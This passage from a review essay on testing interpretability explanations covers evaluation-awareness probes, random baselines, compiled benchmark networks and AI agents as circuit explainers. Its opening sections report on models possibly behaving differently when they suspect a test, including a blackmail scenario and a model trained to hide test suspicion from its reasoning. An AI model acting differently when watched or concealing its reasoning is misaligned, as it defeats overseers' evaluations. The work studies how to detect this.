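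The absence of such a description is even weaker evidence that Claude suspected nothing. In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than Claude's written reasoning did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response could explain part of this, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, and warn that a figure of 20 per cent does not mean Claude believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

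Relying on what the model says is no safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor. Yet without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent.

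Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case with a known answer. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its reply whenever it recognised a test, while leaving its suspicion out of its reasoning. None of the three kinds of tool they tried reliably predicted the sign from earlier activations. They did not try NLAs, which could be tested the same way. The sign is an imperfect label, because the model used it mostly for exam-style questions and seldom for requests from some well-known safety tests.

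Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had more success with simple probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. For every open model they studied, probes could detect from its activations whether it was being evaluated. The two results are compatible, since a probe can detect that a prompt comes from a test even if the model has not recognised it as one.

When a description mentions a test, the safest conclusion is that Claude's activation contains something associated with tests. This is enough reason to distrust a good result and look further, but it doesn't show that Claude refrained from blackmail *because* it suspected a test. That conclusion would most change how people view Claude's behaviour, but it is a causal claim, and NLAs did not help Karvonen and colleagues' agents assess claims of that kind. Researchers can examine it by making the scenario more realistic, or by suppressing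 the internal state, and then counting how often Claude resorts to blackmail.

It also matters when a concept appears in the descriptions. In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. Claude reported 491 as though the calculator had produced it. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the number. An attribution graph showed that Claude had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and relied on that more than on the calculator. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Someone who had read only the description of the answer token could easily have reported that Claude was lying.

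## Which tests separate correct explanations from convincing wrong ones

In six of the seven cases, part of the explanation held up under the test that challenged it. The exception is Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

| Case | What people concluded | Why it convinced them | What challenged it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and GAM charts | The charts showed facts about income, and the model was fit to use | The charts looked reasonable and the tools were popular | Planted faults and rearranged labels | The arithmetic behind the charts |
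| Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders | The maps and features showed what a network had learned | The maps outlined objects, and the features had readable labels | The same analysis with random weights or random parts | Some of the maps, and labels that predict when a feature is active |
| Neurons in BERT | A neuron stood for one subject, such as songs | Its top sentences had an obvious theme | Other collections of text | A few directions that track common words everywhere |
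| Patches in GPT-2 | An MLP carried the signal about the names | Patching one direction in it shifted the answer | Replacing the MLP's whole activation | The signal in the residual stream |
| Small networks | Researchers had found the whole algorithm | The formulas closely matched the outputs | Rival formulas and compact proofs | The circles and the representations |
| Claude's addition | Claude carried the 1 | Schools teach this method | Tracing and interventions | Nothing of Claude's account, but the researchers' account of two pathways passed its tests |
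| Translations of Claude's activations | The text said what Claude was thinking | It was fluent, and another network could rebuild the activation from it | Checks against the source text, and training that began with false descriptions | Broad themes, and some leads that other methods confirmed |

### Four kinds of error

The right remedy depends on why an explanation failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of error:

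- *Estimation error*: the result would change with other data, settings or random starting values, or researchers ran many tests without correcting for chance.
- *Poor fit*: even the best explanation of the kind that researchers allow describes the system badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: researchers measure one thing and claim another. For example, they show that a probe can read a concept from a network's activations and conclude that the network computes that concept.

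The most common error in the seven cases is a mismatch between the evidence and the claim. For example, people treated label scores as evidence that a model had learned a feature, and treated the effect of a patch as evidence that the model relied on the patched value.

The dead salmon study is the standard example of estimation error, and neuron scores that change with the random choice of passages also show it. Attribution graphs often fit poorly, since researchers could make sense of only a minority of them. Non-identifiability is the main problem in networks with spare copies of the same mechanism.

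Some cases are hard to classify. The data scientists misread accurate charts, and the scheme in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of what people understand. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is also difficult, because nobody had inferred it from measurements. The BERT neuron fits under two headings. Its theme changed with the data, which is estimation error, but each list of top sentences was correct for its own collection, and the mistake was to generalize beyond it. The classification of the GPT-2 patch depends on who is right. Makelov and colleagues describe a mismatch, while their critics describe two equally good accounts of one computation.

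More data reduces estimation error but does little about poor fit, mismatches or non-identifiability. Researchers can detect poor fit by reporting how badly their best explanation predicts the system, and random baselines expose many mismatches. Asking more questions can help with non-identifiability. If some explanation answers every question about the network correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that do so but never enlarge it. When several remain, an accurate report gives the whole set, for example "either pathway is enough", rather than only the one the software returned.

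### What passing each test shows

A random baseline shows whether a result depends on what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Researchers analyse the trained network and B random versions of it, count the k random versions that score at least as well, and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

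The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random versions. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. Probes on its later layers did clearly better than probes on versions in which only the token embeddings kept their learned values, so training had added some geographical structure to those layers.

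Passing this test shows that training made a difference, but the network may still not use what the probe found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent grammatical properties that their task does not require. The explanation "this layer uses the verb's tense to decide" could therefore pass the test and still be false.

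A wrong explanation can pass a test on new data if the new data contain the same coincidence as the old. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". One neuron makes it choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, whereas if it represents "man", the model only records a gender the text has stated. More sentences of the same kind would not separate these explanations, but a few about female doctors or male nurses might.

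An intervention can show that changing a part of a system changes the output, yet still suggest the wrong role for that part. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, which suggests that the region produces the song. Yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that receive signals from the region. GPT-2's substitute heads caused a similar difficulty. An explanation is less likely to pass a test by accident if it makes a specific prediction, such as that Claude's answer would switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

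Comparing an explanation with its rivals shows which of them fits best. The best fit can still be wrong if nobody has thought of the correct explanation, as the dispute over group multiplication showed.

A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network, but it checks only the parts of the explanation that it uses. If someone added a false claim about what a vector represents in the model, the guarantee would be just as strong.

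### Networks with a known mechanism

These tests are hard to judge on ordinary networks because nobody knows for certain which explanations should pass. So researchers have built networks whose mechanisms they already know.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

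1. Mark each letter 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the marks showing where "x" appears are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the fractions of "x" so far are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr implements the first step, marking each "x", in an MLP and the other two steps in an attention head. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position: twelve for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. If someone using an interpretability method concludes that the attention head detects the letter "x", anyone can check the program and see that this is wrong.

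Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 dimensions instead of its original 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled version had a separate dimension for each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed one seems to have stored the position as a quantity along a single dimension. Training the compression matrix was enough to make the original program an inexact description of the network.

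Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to get realistic weights without losing the known answer. They trained new networks under three rules:

1. The network must give the right answers.
2. If researchers replace a value in the program with its value on another input, and do the same to the matching part of the network, both must give the same output.
3. If they replace the value of a part outside the intended circuit, the answer must not change.

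Gupta and colleagues added the third rule to an earlier method. Without it, parts outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. Suppose a network has to compute 3x + 2. One part does this, a second adds x, and a third subtracts it again. The network obeys the first two rules, but changing the second part alone changes the answer. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third rule, their networks did contain parts outside the circuit that affected the output.

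InterpBench has 86 of these networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues used 16 to compare five methods of finding circuits. Each method's score was roughly the chance that it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and discards those that make little difference, scored best. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, did poorly, but a version of it that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

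ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two methods about equal. Such circuits are a poor standard for judging these methods. In GPT-2's names circuit, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that some heads outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Replacing the activation of the first MLP changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time, yet the circuit that earlier comparisons treated as correct omits that MLP.

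The intended circuits in InterpBench are not a perfect answer key either. Parts outside the circuits had almost no effect on the output when Gupta and colleagues replaced their values with an average or with values from another input. But in one network, setting a typical part outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75 per cent of the time. Many researchers distrust zeroing because it creates states that no input produces, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not fully explain how the networks work.

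#### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Each of these networks is tiny and performs one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues used two checks to see how realistic their networks were. The weights had a similar distribution to those of networks trained only to give right answers, and ACDC's behavior on those trained networks was closer to its behavior on Gupta's networks than to its behavior on compiled ones. These checks are fairly weak, because networks with similar weight distributions can compute in different ways.

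Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar", but they point out that a method might depend on something that only naturally trained networks have. A method that fails on InterpBench could therefore still work on the largest models, although Gupta and colleagues suggest it would not. For example, InterpBench's networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they obeyed the rules perfectly. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, in which case the ranking partly reflects how the networks were built.

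*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. Its main scores do not depend on a known circuit. In one half of the benchmark, each method produces circuits of various sizes, and the score reflects how much of the model's behaviour they preserve. The other half tests methods that locate where a model represents a given variable. The evaluators change the variable there and check whether the output changes as expected.

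The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each part's effect or learned which parts to keep. The best method for finding variables was DAS, the technique at the centre of the GPT-2 dispute. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons.

Scores have since risen. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, describes gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from discarding parts whose effects were unstable. Methods that use more flexible, non-linear functions substantially improved scores for finding variables.

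The gains for variables should not count as progress until they are compared with a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a flexible enough search can score highly on such interventions even if the network does not work as the explanation describes. It cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of this type can in general produce explanations even for random networks. A higher score could therefore mean that the search is better at finding a variable the model uses, or that it is better at constructing one.

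### The assumptions behind causal claims

A benchmark cannot check an explanation of a new model, but the people who propose the explanation can state the assumptions their evidence depends on. One assumption behind activation patching is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. For sparse autoencoders, one is that the dictionary contains the features the model itself uses, rather than one of many possible sets.

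Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, reported that none of the 30 published papers in their larger audit had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. However, the two people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. Readers can rarely tell from an abstract whether a paper has a particular section, so this result shows only that assumptions were not prominent.

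A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because it covered their main text. None of the ten had a dedicated section either, though six discussed their assumptions in part. One person classified the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately rather than at random. The ten included the original study of the names circuit.

The two readers also counted how many of the 30 abstracts used a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. They found between 19 and 26, depending on how they settled disagreements. They agreed only moderately on this question, and they agreed just 57 per cent of the time on whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions.

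Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They also want the paper to list its assumptions, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They borrow this practice from economics, where authors have to defend the assumptions that let them infer a cause from data.

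Critics would have known what to check if the original paper on the names circuit had included a statement of this kind. Makelov and colleagues investigated dormant pathways a year later. Similarly, researchers had labelled sparse autoencoder features for some time before Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model and found that about a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one.

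Stating an assumption does not make it true, and Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the section with stock phrases. Requiring authors to test one of the assumptions is the most valuable part of the proposal and the part that takes the most work.

### Predictions fixed in advance

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized researchers for relying on attractive pictures and intuition, and for seldom saying what result would prove an explanation wrong. One of their examples is a neuron that responds most strongly to random television static. An image designed to activate this neuron as much as possible may turn out plain grey. Testing the explanation "this neuron responds to plain grey" on photographs of grey walls would soon reveal the mistake.

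Lee and colleagues likewise want claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They consider an explanation predictive if it identifies inputs the model will fail on before anyone has observed those failures.

A prediction is most informative when rival explanations disagree about it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the brain showed which movement was coming. Each half might have kept its own plan, both might have kept copies of the same plan, or each might have depended on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. So either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing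 only one side would not have shown that its recovery depended on the other.

For a language model, Hu and colleagues recommend writing down what operation a part performs, which later values should change if researchers disturb that part, and which should stay the same. Listing the values that should stay the same matters because a crude disturbance changes almost everything.

Fixing the predictions in advance prevents researchers from running many interventions and reporting only the ones that agree with their story. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it for interpretability too, but exempts exploratory work, since researchers need to explore a network before they have anything to predict. But a paper can present an exploratory finding as a tested one,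 and readers cannot tell without a dated record of the prediction.

### AI agents as the experts

The experts who explain networks may increasingly be AI systems. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents do this. They wrote down the role of each of the 163 parts in the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. They left out the names task because an agent might remember the published answer.

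Each agent received a circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each part, it inspected the activations, proposed a role, designed an intervention to test the proposal and wrote the code to run it. If the result counted against the proposal, it tried again, making up to three proposals per part. Finally, it assigned each part one of five types of role, described the part in words and said what task the whole network performed.

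Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample. For 17 of the parts, human judges also rated the agents' test plans from 0 to 2.

| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of descriptions (0–1) | Correct task | Quality of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
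| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

Of the 163 parts, 72 had the same type of role, so an agent that always chose that type would have been right 44 per cent of the time. This makes the types look easier to identify than they are. The agents did better than 44 per cent, but they described what each part did much less accurately than they identified its type. All four models are behind the best current ones, so newer agents would probably score higher.

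The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost always proposed roles that followed from what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the proposal.

Accuracy fell surprisingly little when Claude's agent skipped the tests altogether. It still identified 73 per cent of the types and 65 per cent of the tasks. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did on the same networks, but it intervened on only 15 of them. For four others, it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the examples. Its answers could be right, but they were guesses about the mechanism based on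 the behaviour, much like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

Khan and colleagues then tested three of the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers, which an earlier study had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They used their own interventions to work out the roles of the circuit's ten parts, and human judges compared the agents' descriptions with these. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the built networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often described a signal that merely accompanied the answer as one that caused it.

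Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks that use built networks. In those networks, the training rules prevent parts outside the circuit from affecting the answer. The circuit in Llama included redundant parts that looked important but made little difference, so an agent that skipped or misread the tests was more likely to go wrong. Khan and colleagues conclude that people should accept an agent's explanation only after a successful intervention, and that reviewers should be able to see the failed experiments.

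### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think the search for the correct explanation is a mistake. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pragmatic approach, which aims at safety measures that work on specific tasks, and an ambitious one, which aims at complete understanding. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone do a stated job, such as correcting a model's errors, even if it doesn't match the model's computation in every respect.

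One advantage of this position is that a stated job gives researchers something to measure. It also avoids arguments about which of two equivalent descriptions is true. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that assesses arthritis in knee X-rays. It predicts medical concepts that doctors have specified, then bases its assessment on them. When experts corrected the predicted concepts, the assessments improved significantly. A hospital could reasonably use such a system without a theory of how its neurons work.

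*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts the pragmatic view and holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but it argues that claims of usefulness need the same controls as any other claim. Otherwise researchers may credit an explanation with a benefit that a random one would also have provided, as happened with the placebo charts for Airbnb prices.

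A harder problem is that an explanation that is useful today may fail when conditions change. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature that researchers had linked to a model's refusals of harmful requests. The autoencoder was trained on conversations, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who used it to monitor refusals would have had a useful tool for chats but no warning that it didn't work elsewhere. The knee system has a similar limit, because concepts that experts choose for one task often help little with another.

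A pragmatist can reply that developers should state the conditions under which they tested a tool, and retest it when the model or its use changes. This is a good answer for refusals, because people can see whether a model refused and count the tool's mistakes. It works less well for a tool meant to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested or is hiding its aims. Developers usually have no independent record of either, so they cannot count the mistakes and must base their confidence in the tool on evidence about how it works.
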